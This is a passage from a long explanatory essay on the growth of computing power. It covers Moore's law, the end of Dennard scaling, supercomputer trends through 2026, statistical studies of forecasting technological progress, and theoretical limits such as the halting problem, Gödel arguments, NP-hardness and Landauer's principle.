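Moore's law concerns only the number of components on a chip, though people often use the name for this whole history. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, published it in 1965. At that time, putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, until defects ruined too many chips. Moore observed that the number of components per chip at which each one was cheapest had been doubling about every year. Koomey and colleagues report that he changed the doubling time to two years in 1975.

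By one account, Moore never stated the popular version of his law, that computing performance doubles every 18 months. Nordhaus, however, gives 18 months as Moore's revised forecast for the chips themselves. Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, also use 18 months, for the period after about 1972. Transistor counts on microprocessors doubled about every 1.8 years between 1971 and 2006, so Moore's 1975 figure was roughly right and his 1965 figure didn't last.

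Moore's law can't be the cause of all of the growth in computing power, since the cost of computing had been falling quickly for twenty years before Moore wrote. The law also describes the number of transistors on a chip, not the computer's speed. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001 computing power grew 18 per cent a year faster than expected from the number of transistors.

Koomey and colleagues explain that Moore's law became something of a self-fulfilling prophecy because chip makers planned around it. This makes the trend more reliable as long as companies can and will pay for it. The steady curve doesn't show the rising cost of sustaining it. Bell and Gray noted that the price of a chip factory appeared to double with each generation of chips, about every three years, or tenfold in a decade. Sales grew so much that the cost per transistor still fell.

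### What ended in the mid-2000s

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had worked out in 1974 how to get all three benefits at once, and engineers call the rule Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds for a given voltage), V is the voltage, and f is the clock speed, the number of times a second that the chip takes a step. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of what it was:

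1. It takes up 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of the old area, and its capacitance falls to 0.7.
2. They lower the voltage to 0.7 as well, so each switch takes 0.7 × 0.7² ≈ 0.34 of the old energy.
3. The smaller transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often, so its power is 0.34 × 1.4, or about half.

A transistor that uses half the power and takes up half the area gives off as much heat per square millimetre as before. The manufacturer can therefore fit twice as many transistors on the chip, and run them 40 per cent faster, without better cooling.

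The voltage step failed first, because a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage rises steeply as designers lower the voltage at which it turns on. By the early 2000s they could no longer lower the voltage much. If the voltage stays the same, each switch takes 0.7 times the old energy instead of 0.34 times. At 1.4 times the clock speed, the transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the chip gives off twice as much heat per square millimetre. Chips already gave off nearly as much heat as cooling could remove, so manufacturers stopped raising the clock speed.

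The processor in the 2005 Dell office desktop ran at 3 gigahertz, or 3 billion steps a second. The processors in LineShine, the fastest supercomputer of 2026, run at 1.55 gigahertz, about half that rate.

Gains in energy efficiency also slowed. In their 2011 paper, Koomey and colleagues described a doubling every year and a half as the long-term trend and expected it to continue. Koomey later re-analysed the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that the doubling time had been 2.6 years since 2000. The average over six decades had hidden a slowdown that was already under way when the 2011 paper came out. According to *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency*, doubling every year and a half gives a hundredfold improvement in a decade, whereas doubling every two and a half years gives only a sixteenfold one.

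### Doing more things at once

Moore's law outlived Dennard scaling, so manufacturers still had more transistors to use each year. They spent them on additional cores, which are processors that share a chip and can work at the same time. LineShine shows how far this has gone. IT-Online reports that it has about 13.8 million cores, with 304 on each chip. Its advantage over ENIAC is the product of three numbers:

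- Its clock takes 1.55 billion steps a second, which is 310,000 for each of ENIAC's additions.
- It has 13.8 million cores.
- Each core completes about 103 operations per step.

Multiplied together, they give the 440 trillion in the original calculation. The faster clock accounts for only 18 of the 48.6 doublings, and the other 30 come from doing many operations at once.

A faster clock speeds up every program, while more cores speed up only the work that a programmer can divide among them. If 1 per cent of a calculation has to happen in order, even an unlimited number of cores can't make it more than 100 times faster (computer scientists call this Amdahl's law). The Baby's search for a factor would divide well because each core could try different numbers, but a calculation in which every step needs the previous result couldn't be divided at all.

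Even LineShine's speed depends on the test. On a second benchmark, HPCG, in which the processors spend much more of their time fetching data, it reached 22 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is the best HPCG result in the world but 1 per cent of its official speed.

The other response to the end of Dennard scaling was to build chips for narrower purposes. Graphics processors, designed to compute the colours of many points on a screen at once, turned out to suit scientific calculations and the training of AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), 291 of the 500 machines on the November list use such accelerators. Accelerators run even faster when a program can use shorter, less precise numbers, as most AI programs can. LineShine, the machine at the top of the TOP500, has no accelerators. It came only fourth on a benchmark that permits shorter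 numbers, with 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so it isn't the fastest machine for AI.

### Current rates for supercomputers

The speed of the list's fastest machine has grown more slowly in each successive period:

| List | Fastest machine | FLOP/s | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5 | 6.0 × 10^10 | |
| November 2006 | Blue Gene/L | 2.8 × 10^14 | 1.1 years |
| November 2020 | Fugaku | 4.4 × 10^17 | 1.3 years |
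| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 × 10^18 | 2.6 years |

The combined speed of all 500 machines on the list is a steadier guide than the speed of the record holder, because a single machine can arrive early or late. The total was 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s in November 2020, when TOP500 (2020) already described the growth curve as flattening. By November 2026 it was 19.57 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so it had doubled every 2.0 years on average. Over the same period, the speed needed to get on the list doubled only every 5.4 years. According to Tom's Hardware, the total grew by 4.4 per cent in the latest six months, and at that rate it would take eight years to double.

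The slowdown seems to have two causes. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*, an article in a trade publication on large computers, dates its beginning to 2008, well before the AI boom, and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling. The recent drop in new machines seems to have a different cause. Only 27 of the 500 were new in November 2026, the lowest number since the list began. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports the organisers' explanation that AI companies are buying up the chips and memory. Those companies' data centres are mostly absent from the ranking. Some large scientific machines are missing too, because, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025), several Chinese laboratories and an American centre in Illinois don't submit results. The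 list therefore understates how much computing power the world is adding.

The figures for energy efficiency are harder to explain away. Frontier, the American machine that took first place in 2022, does 55 billion FLOP for each joule of electricity. El Capitan, which replaced it in 2024, does 61 billion, and LineShine, the newest of the three leaders, is the least efficient at 52 billion. The most efficient machine of any size on the list is KAIROS, in Toulouse, which does 73.3 billion according to NVIDIA, the maker of its processors. That is a third more than Frontier, whereas efficiency would have more than tripled since 2022 at Koomey's slower rate of doubling every 2.6 years.

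Part of this slowdown may come from the choice of test, which requires full-length numbers. Chip designers have lately put much of their effort into arithmetic with shorter numbers for AI, and those gains don't count towards the ranking. So improvement in energy efficiency has clearly slowed for traditional scientific computing, but it may have slowed less for AI.

### Better chips and larger budgets

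Among current measures, the fastest growth is in AI hardware. ITPro cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. That is a doubling about every nine months, compared with about 11 months in Nordhaus's fastest decade, 1985–95. But Epoch AI's figure measures the quantity of computing power sold, so it would double if customers bought twice as many of the same chip, even with no improvement in the technology.

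In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Anton Korinek (2024) separates the effects of larger budgets and better hardware for the largest AI models. The computation used to train them had doubled every six months, growing 16-fold in two years. Korinek assumes that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years, in line with Moore's law. On that assumption, spending grew eightfold over two years (16 divided by 2), or nearly tripled every year. Larger budgets therefore accounted for three of every four doublings, and better hardware for one.

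The two-year figure for chips is the weak point, because Korinek takes it from Moore's law, which counts components, rather than from the prices AI companies pay. Hardware's contribution is larger if price-performance has improved faster than that, and smaller if shortages have pushed prices up. Still, two years is plausible next to the historical figures. It is a slower rate than Nordhaus found for every period except 1975–85. Extending his series from 2003 at that rate would give about 49 doublings of computing power per dollar from 1945 to 2026, or one every 1.65 years, which is almost the same as the simple comparison between ENIAC and LineShine.

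Dividing Epoch AI's figure in the same way suggests that better chips contributed about 1.4-fold growth a year and larger purchases about 1.8-fold. Supercomputers have also grown through spending, as LineShine's electricity supply shows. Nordhaus noted that a $50 million supercomputer IBM sold in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a 2004 Dell computer. Governments paid extra for such machines to get answers sooner.

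The distinction between better chips and higher spending matters most for forecasts. If the price-performance of chips doubled every two years, the same budget would buy about a thousand times as much computation after twenty years. Spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for nearly that long. If it grew eightfold every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost more than $3 trillion in 2034.

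## How well past growth has predicted later growth

Forecasts that extend the past growth of computing power can be wrong if its doubling time changes. Researchers can estimate how large the error might be with a hindcast, in which they use the record up to some past year to forecast the following years, then compare the forecast with what happened. Computing has only one history, so the main studies pool its record with those of dozens of other technologies, as varied as milk and memory chips.

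### Moore's law against Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the cost of 62 technologies. For each one they had between 10 and 39 years of figures on production and on the price or cost of one unit after inflation. They mainly wanted to know which of several proposed laws forecasts best. The two that matter most here are:

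- **Moore's law**, in a general form that applies to any product: cost falls by the same percentage every year.
- **Wright's law**, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936: cost falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles.

Moore's law is cost = B × e^(−rt), where t is time, and Wright's law is cost = B × x^(−w), where x is cumulative production. B, r and w are constants for each technology. People usually explain Wright's law as learning by doing.

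The researchers chose a technology and a year, fitted each law to all the data before that year, and forecast the cost in every later year. They repeated this for each possible starting year, which gave them 37,745 forecast errors for five laws. They had begun with six laws but dropped Nordhaus's, which combined time and cumulative production, because it fitted the past well but produced large, erratic errors when forecasting. A close fit to eighty years of history is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence that a law will forecast well.

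For the other laws, the error grew in a fairly regular way. The square root of the error, measured in base-10 logarithms, started at about 0.17 and rose by about 0.025 for each year ahead. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the sum is:

(0.17 + 0.025 × 20)² ≈ 0.45, and 10^0.45 ≈ 2.8

A typical 20-year forecast of cost was too high or too low by a factor of nearly three. For ten years the factor is 1.5. These are averages across technologies that differed a lot in how predictable their costs were. At the rates of error growth that Nagy and colleagues found, the 20-year factor would be about 1.2 for the steadiest technologies and almost nine for the least predictable. Beer, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

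The choice of law mattered much less than the choice of technology. Wright's law did best, but Moore's did almost as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) similarly found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, because production of most of these goods grew exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years, and each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth, the cost falls by a fifth every two years, which fits Moore's law.

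The two laws make different predictions if annual production stops growing. Suppose manufacturers have made 10 million units of a product and keep making a million a year. The total takes ten years to double, then another twenty to double again. Progress would slow accordingly under Wright's law but continue at the same pace under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues had hardly any cases in which annual production fell significantly, so their data can't be used to tell which law would be right. This is a gap in the evidence for premise 4, that progress continues at its past pace, because spending on computers can't keep growing as it has lately.

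### Trends as random walks

The study by Nagy and colleagues measured how wrong the forecasts had been. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went further and derived how wrong they should be, given the length of the record and the distance ahead. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Their model for the logarithm of cost, y, is a random walk with drift:

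y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n is a random shock that differs from year to year. The typical size of the shocks is K, the volatility. (Strictly, it is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the natural logarithm of cost.)

In a random walk, shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises a product's price by 30 per cent this year, a forecaster who assumes a fixed trend line expects the price to drop back to the line, while one who assumes a random walk expects it to fall at the usual rate from its new, higher level. Nagy and colleagues had used fixed trend lines, but Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk did better on average, especially for forecasts only a few years ahead.

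A forecast τ years ahead takes the latest value and adds τ times the average yearly change over the last m years. It can go wrong for two reasons:

1. The future brings τ new shocks. Each has variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute K²τ.
2. The forecaster has only estimated the drift. An average of m yearly changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in it by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ², so this contributes K²τ²/m.

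The variance of the forecast error is the sum of the two:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The typical error is the square root of this. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of forecasts should miss by less.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all, basing each on only the previous five yearly changes. Many of the forecasts overlap and so are not independent tests, which the researchers allowed for by running the same procedure on simulated data. The errors grew with τ about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted because good and bad years each tend to come in runs. When the researchers added this tendency to the model, it fitted the size of the errors as well.

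The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower on average than forecast, although few of the series were long enough to test this.

The test probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers decided which technologies were improving by looking at each whole record, including the years they then forecast. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13 per cent a year in their data, was among the 13 technologies they left out. A forecaster in the 1950s would not have known to leave it out. So the results apply to technologies that did keep improving, and give less guidance on whether a particular technology will.

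### The formula applied to computing

Consider someone in 1950 with five years of data on electronic computers who wants to forecast 50 years ahead:

√(50 + 50²/5) = √550 ≈ 23, so the typical error is about 23K

Now take someone with 80 years of data who wants to forecast 20 years ahead:

√(20 + 20²/80) = √25 = 5, so the typical error is 5K

Converting these to ordinary numbers requires a value for K. Farmer and Lafond estimate 0.24 for the cost of transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory. With the transistor figure, the forecaster of 1950 should expect to be wrong by a factor of e^(23.5 × 0.24), or about 280, and the forecaster with 80 years of data by a factor of e^1.2, or 3.3.

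Measured in time, computer hardware has been more predictable than its rapid growth suggests. Transistor costs fell so fast (a drift of −0.50 a year) that they dropped by a factor of 3.3 in 2.4 years. The 20-year forecast would therefore get the cost wrong by about that factor but the date by only a couple of years. Even the 1950 forecast would be only about 11 years early or late. For solar panels, which improved more slowly, the same 5K amounts to seven or eight years.

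These are the most favourable estimates. Allowing for how good and bad years cluster raises the two errors from 23K to about 31K and from 5K to about 7K. The forecaster of 1950 would also have to estimate K from only five numbers, which adds further error.

The two cases also differ in where the error comes from. In the 1950 case, 500 of the 550 under the square root come from not knowing the growth rate. With 80 years of data, that term is only 5 out of 25, and the other 20 come from shocks that haven't happened yet. If the formula's assumptions hold, even an infinitely long record would only reduce the typical error of a 20-year forecast from 5K to 4.5K.

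The main assumption is that μ and K never change. Suppose that computing power has doubled every 1.5 years for 80 years, and that on the day of the forecast the doubling time lengthens to 2.5 years. (Koomey found about this much slowing in energy efficiency after 2000.) Over the next 20 years:

1. The forecast is growth by a factor of 2^(20 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 10,300.
2. The actual growth is 2^(20 ÷ 2.5) = 256.
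3. The forecast is too high by a factor of 40.

With K at 0.24, the formula gives odds of about one in a thousand for overshooting that badly. The 80 years of data don't improve the forecast, and for a while they make it worse, because ten years after the change an 80-year average would still consist almost entirely of the old rate.

One remedy is to use only recent data. A forecast based on the last five years of data would fully reflect the new rate within five years, but when nothing has changed, using so short a window doubles the typical error of a 20-year forecast, from 5K to K√(20 + 20²/5) = 10K. Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 years, the longest for which they had a reasonable number of technologies. They accept that trends sometimes break, but argue that the breaks in their data were not large or common enough to make forecasting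 useless. This is a fair reading of their results, since the errors they measured include the effect of any breaks.

But none of their tests used a window close to 80 years. They also mention studies which found that computers improved at an increasing rate over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. So the 5K figure relies on the formula well outside the range where anyone has checked it. It is best treated as the error that would remain if the trend didn't break.

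### Bell and Gray's forecast for 2047

There is also a real forecast to check. In March 1997 Gordon Bell and Jim Gray, both then at Microsoft, looked back over computing since 1947 and projected it forward by another fifty years. Bell and Gray assumed no major discontinuities and no unforeseen inventions, and gave two figures for how much more powerful the computers of 2047 would be:

- At least 100,000 times, which they called "safe to predict". An industry roadmap promised 450 times as many transistors on a chip by 2010. After that, growth of only 16 per cent a year would be enough.
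- About 10 billion times, if processing, storage and networks kept improving by 60 per cent a year. They rounded this to a hundredfold every decade, and five decades of that make 10 billion.

It is now 29 years later, so the two curves should have reached these points:

1. Trend: 1.6^29 ≈ 830,000 (or 630,000 with their rounding).
2. Safe: 450 × 1.16^16 ≈ 4,800, counting 16 years from 2010 to 2026.

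The fastest computer on the list of June 1997 was ASCI Red, an American machine for defence research. It was the first to pass a trillion FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. It had 7,264 Pentium Pro processors, which TOP500 lists with a clock speed of 200 megahertz. LineShine's 13.8 million cores are spread over about 45,000 chips. Dividing each machine's speed by its number of chips and cores gives several answers to how far computers have come:

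| Measure | 1997 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine, FLOP/s | 1.07 × 10^12 | 2.20 × 10^18 | 2,060,000 times |
| One chip in it, FLOP/s | 1.47 × 10^8 | 4.85 × 10^13 | 330,000 times |
| One core in it, FLOP/s | 1.47 × 10^8 | 1.59 × 10^11 | 1,080 times |
| Clock speed, steps per second | 2.0 × 10^8 | 1.55 × 10^9 | 7.8 times |

The fastest machine, LineShine, is two and a half times as fast as the trend curve predicted, partly because it has about six times as many chips as ASCI Red. A single chip falls short of the curve by the same factor, and even this comparison favours the newer chip, which is large and specialised, while the Pentium Pro was sold in office computers. Both results are close for a forecast of growth by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Both have also passed the "safe" figure for 2047, 21 years early.

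Farmer and Lafond's formula puts the typical error of a forecast 29 years ahead, based on 50 years of data, at K√(29 + 29²/50) ≈ 6.8K. Nobody has estimated K for this series, but if it were 0.24, as it is for transistor costs, the typical error would be a factor of about five. A miss by a factor of two and a half in either direction is well within that.

The speed of a single core, however, is nearly 800 times below the trend curve and more than four times below the safe one. Bell and Gray meant their safe figure to be a minimum, and by Farmer and Lafond's formula, speed was extremely unlikely to fall below it. But once clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, the 1997 trend no longer held for any calculation that programmers can't divide among many cores.

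Memory chips have also fallen below the safe curve. Bell and Gray repeated the roadmap's forecast that chips would hold 8 gigabytes by 2010, up from 64 megabits (8 megabytes) in 1996. The largest ordinary memory chips on sale in 2024 held 4 gigabytes, about 500 times the 1996 figure, while the safe curve required about 3,600 times by then. Computers have more memory than this comparison implies because manufacturers can fit more chips, but the extra chips cost money.

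The fastest computers kept to the trend, but with a design that Bell and Gray had not expected. They thought it unlikely that clusters of loosely connected computers would be much use for scientific work, because the parts of a scientific problem need to exchange so much data. They expected scientists to keep using descendants of the Cray supercomputers, in which several very fast processors share one memory. Instead, the speed record went to machines that link tens of thousands of separate chips through a network. This supports the reply to Popper that people can sometimes forecast a rate of progress without knowing the inventions behind it. Bell and Gray anticipated this kind of error, warning that a vision of the future may be clear even when its author is "probably completely wrong" about the technology.

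The average since 1997 also hides a change of pace. In June 2012 the fastest machine was Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which R&D World lists at 16.32 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Splitting the period there gives:

1. 1997 to 2012: growth of 15,300 times in 15 years, or 90 per cent a year. The trend curve had reached only 1,150, so the record was 13 times ahead of it.
2. 2012 to 2026: growth of 135 times in 14 years, or 42 per cent a year.

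In 2012 the forecast would have looked far too cautious. Since then the record has grown more slowly than the trend and lost most of its lead. If it keeps growing at 42 per cent a year until 2047, it will reach about 3 billion times the 1997 figure, a third of the level the trend predicts. At the slower pace since 2020, a doubling every 2.6 years, it will reach about 560 million times the 1997 figure, which is about 18 times too low.

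Supercomputers may no longer be the right machines to check, however. ITPro reports Epoch AI's estimate that the two largest AI data centres together have the computing power of 2.12 million H100s, a graphics processor from Nvidia. One H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on the short numbers that AI programs use, so the two sites could do about 2 × 10^21. That is roughly 270 times LineShine's score on the benchmark that allows short numbers, although the figure for the data centres is a theoretical maximum and LineShine's is a measured speed. By this standard, the hardware of 2026 is far above Bell and Gray's trend. But this compares commercial sites that have enormous budgets with a government machine from 1997, so the difference reflects willingness to spend at least as much as technological progress.

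In a closing section on what could go wrong, Bell and Gray asked whether new and useful applications would keep appearing, because these pay for the investment that leads to the next ones. They called this the "technology flywheel", and it resembles the idea behind Wright's law, in which costs fall because people keep buying. AI is currently the application that pays for most of the growth, so the trend to 2047 depends partly on how much customers will pay for AI over the next two decades. The hardware record since 1947 contains very little information about that.

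## What theory shows computers can never do

Hindcasts can measure how far off predictions from a trend tend to be, but they can't show where the trend has to stop. Mathematicians and physicists have proved that some things are impossible for every computer, including those not yet built. So conclusion A, that nobody knows the limits of what machines can do, is false if taken literally. It could still be true of the limits that matter for conclusion B, those that would keep machines from outstripping humans.

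### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run for ever. A program that counts to ten clearly stops, but it is much harder to tell with one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that isn't the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach suggested in 1742 that no such number exists, in which case the program never stops, but nobody has proved him right or wrong.

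The halting problem is to write a single program that can examine any program and its input and always report correctly whether it will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write one. In its usual modern form, the proof runs like this:

1. Suppose someone has written such a program, H.
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of any program P, D runs H to find out whether P would stop if it had its own text as input. If the answer is yes, D goes round in circles for ever. If the answer is no, D stops.
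3. Now give D its own text. If H's answer is that D will stop, D runs for ever. If the answer is that D will run for ever, D stops.
4. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

Turing published this proof five years before Zuse finished the Z3. It depends only on a machine's ability to treat the text of a program as data, not on speed, memory or components. Every stored-program computer since the Baby has had that ability. Scientific American's *Will Computers Ever Know Everything?* reports that Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges ranks this work on the limits of computation above everything else Turing did, including his codebreaking.

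Strictly, the theorem is about machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so an observer could watch it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself for ever. But Turing estimated that the Manchester computer of 1950 had about 10^50,000 states, and the observer might have to wait for nearly that many steps.

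The theorem also allows programs that are right about most cases and give no answer in the others. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, points out that programmers solve the halting problem when they review each other's code, as do teachers when they mark programming exams. They can do this because ordinary programs are much simpler than the worst ones, though no reviewer has determined whether Goldbach's program halts.

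A stranger way around the limit would be a device that isn't a computer in Turing's sense. The paper *Hypercomputation* argues that how much we can compute is a question for physics rather than mathematics. A machine that took one second over its first step, half a second over the next, and kept halving the time would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds, so it could run Goldbach's program to the end and report what happened. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, accepts that some physical theories allow this when taken in isolation, but adds that modern physics raises severe barriers. Nobody has built such a device, and quantum computers don't qualify, because the halting theorem applies to them too.

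### Whether Gödel's theorem places people above machines

A proof that machines can't do something doesn't place them below humans unless humans can do it. The best-known attempt to show that humans can do something machines can't starts from a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. For any system of axioms and rules, F, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement, G, that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, G would be false, and F would have proved a falsehood about arithmetic. So if F is consistent, G is true but F can't prove it.

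The Oxford philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961:

1. A machine that proves arithmetical statements by fixed rules is equivalent to some system F.
2. If F is consistent, there is a true statement G that the machine can't prove.
3. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't. The same goes for every machine, so the human mind is not a machine.

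The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he expected a future theory of quantum gravity to describe it.

Turing had already replied to an earlier form of the argument in 1950, calling it "the mathematical objection". His version used his own theorem. An interrogator describes a machine closely related to the one being questioned, and asks whether the described machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. The machine being questioned must either answer wrongly or never reply. Turing's short answer was that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limitation. He granted that catching a machine out makes us feel superior. But he pointed out that we often give wrong answers ourselves,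 and that each success is over only one machine, with "no question of triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines", because another machine might answer the question that the first could not.

In 1960 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam found what is probably the argument's worst fault, in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if F is consistent*, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody could tell this by inspecting a set of rules complicated enough to reproduce all of a mathematician's thinking. Experts have misjudged far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902, when his second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the system contained a contradiction.

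Lucas and Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their errors, so the argument should rest on their considered judgement and not on every slip. That is a fair description of mathematics. But step 3 requires knowing in advance that no errors are left, which is different from correcting them when they turn up. A machine could also correct its errors.

Other replies accept more of the argument but show that little follows from it. Paul Benacerraf, a philosopher of mathematics, concluded in 1967 that it proves at most that if I am a machine, I can't find out which one. C. H. Whiteley asked in 1962 what Lucas would make of a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, while Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, but nobody would conclude that he is less intelligent. Gödel himself was more careful than Lucas,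 saying in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that humans can never solve. He preferred the first alternative but didn't claim to have proved it.

Few logicians accept the Lucas–Penrose argument. If it were sound, it would refute B on the strictest definition, which requires machines to beat humans in every domain, because humans would be better at recognising that Gödel statements are true. Machines could still surpass humans at engineering or medicine. And if the brain does use an uncomputable process, engineers might learn to build a device that uses it too.

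### Problems that take too many steps

Because of the combinatorial explosion that troubled early AI research, many problems that a computer can solve in principle take more steps than any computer will ever perform. Suppose a courier has to divide some parcels between two vans so that both carry exactly the same weight. (This is easy if the weights are small whole numbers, so assume that the courier has extremely precise scales.) Each parcel can go in either van, so there are 2^n ways to divide n parcels, and every extra parcel doubles the number. If a machine could test one division with each operation, which is generous, this is how many parcels it could deal with in a day by trying every possibility:

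| Machine | Divisions tested per second | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 5,000 | 28 |
| LineShine | 2.2 × 10^18 | 77 |
| A machine 1,000 times faster than LineShine | 2.2 × 10^21 | 87 |

A thousandfold increase in speed adds only ten parcels, because 2^10 is 1,024. Computing power grew by a factor of 440 trillion from 1945 to 2026, which added 49 parcels.

A better method helps the courier more than another decade of faster machines. One such method splits the parcels into two groups, lists every total that each group can produce, sorts the lists, and looks for totals that match up. This takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, so the same machine can handle about twice as many parcels if it has enough memory for the lists. But the number of steps still grows exponentially, and a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about 20 more parcels.

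Nobody knows whether a much better method exists. Checking a proposed answer is quick, since the courier only has to weigh the two vans. Computer scientists use NP for the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, and P for those that it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The parcel problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a quick method for it would give a quick method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and therefore that P and NP are different, but no one has proved it.

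Markov counts this lack of proof as a serious weakness in many supposed limits on computing. People have looked for quick methods for decades without success, which is strong evidence for the conjecture. However, Markov reports that Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the study of algorithms, argues that nothing we know today contradicts the opposite answer. Researchers have shown that whole categories of proof technique can't settle the matter, which helped them reject a highly technical proof attempt in August 2010. Internet commerce depends on factoring large numbers being hard, but nobody has proved that it is either, and a large enough quantum computer could in theory do it quickly.

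Mathematicians have proved some limits of this type. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the number of steps needed to decide who can force a win in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. Their theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary board, which is only one size. Hutter notes that searching every line of play to the end would give perfect chess on that board but isn't feasible in our universe, then adds that the universe may contain enough matter to do it, though probably not for Go. Machines play both games far from perfectly and still beat the best human players. Such limits don't prevent machines from surpassing humans, because humans are subject to them too.

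Exponential limits also describe the worst case, and people seldom need the worst case solved exactly. The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points, which, as far as anyone knows, takes exponential time in the worst case. But in 2006 William Cook and his colleagues found a route through 85,900 points from the layout of a chip and proved that it was the shortest. Approximate answers are easier still to find for trips on a flat map. Markov warns, however, that for some problems even a good approximation is as hard to find as the exact answer.

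### The energy needed to erase a bit

Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that erasing one bit, meaning one binary digit, of information releases heat of at least

k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree) and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The reason is that the laws of motion never merge two different states into one. If a memory cell that could have held 0 or 1 now holds 0 in either case, the difference has to survive somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules as heat. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

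The gap between this limit and LineShine follows from the speed and power that TOP500 lists:

1. 4.22 × 10^7 joules a second ÷ 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s ≈ 1.9 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP.
2. 1.9 × 10^-11 ÷ 2.9 × 10^-21 ≈ 6.6 billion.

The true gap is smaller, because one FLOP erases many bits. It takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 64 bits unless the machine keeps a record. That alone cuts the gap to about 100 million. The circuit that does the arithmetic also contains thousands of logic gates, most of which lose information whenever they operate. If one FLOP erases 10,000 bits, which is a rough guess, the gap is about 660,000.

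This matters for premise 4, that progress continues for decades at its past pace. Suppose LineShine's successors keep doubling in speed every 1.67 years without drawing more electricity. They would hit Landauer's limit in about 54 years if each FLOP erased one bit, and in about 32 years if it erased 10,000. A proved physical limit could therefore end the historical trend for chips of the present type within the period that B covers. But even after 32 years, the machines would be several hundred thousand times as fast as LineShine, and they could go faster still with more electricity.

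Computers might also avoid the limit, because Landauer's principle applies only to operations that lose information. If a machine adds 5 and 3 and keeps only the 8, it can't recover the two numbers. If it keeps the 5 as well, it can work out that the other number was 3, so the step is reversible and has no minimum energy requirement. Lloyd writes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do every calculation with reversible steps alone.

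Reversible computing is hard to put into practice. Markov describes superconducting circuits, cooled to four degrees above absolute zero, that gave off less heat than Landauer's limit but apparently couldn't be scaled up. He adds that ordinary chips lose 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them. Those parts are already logically reversible, so changing the logic wouldn't recover that energy. Correcting errors also uses energy, because the computer has to erase the wrong bits.

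### The fastest possible kilogram

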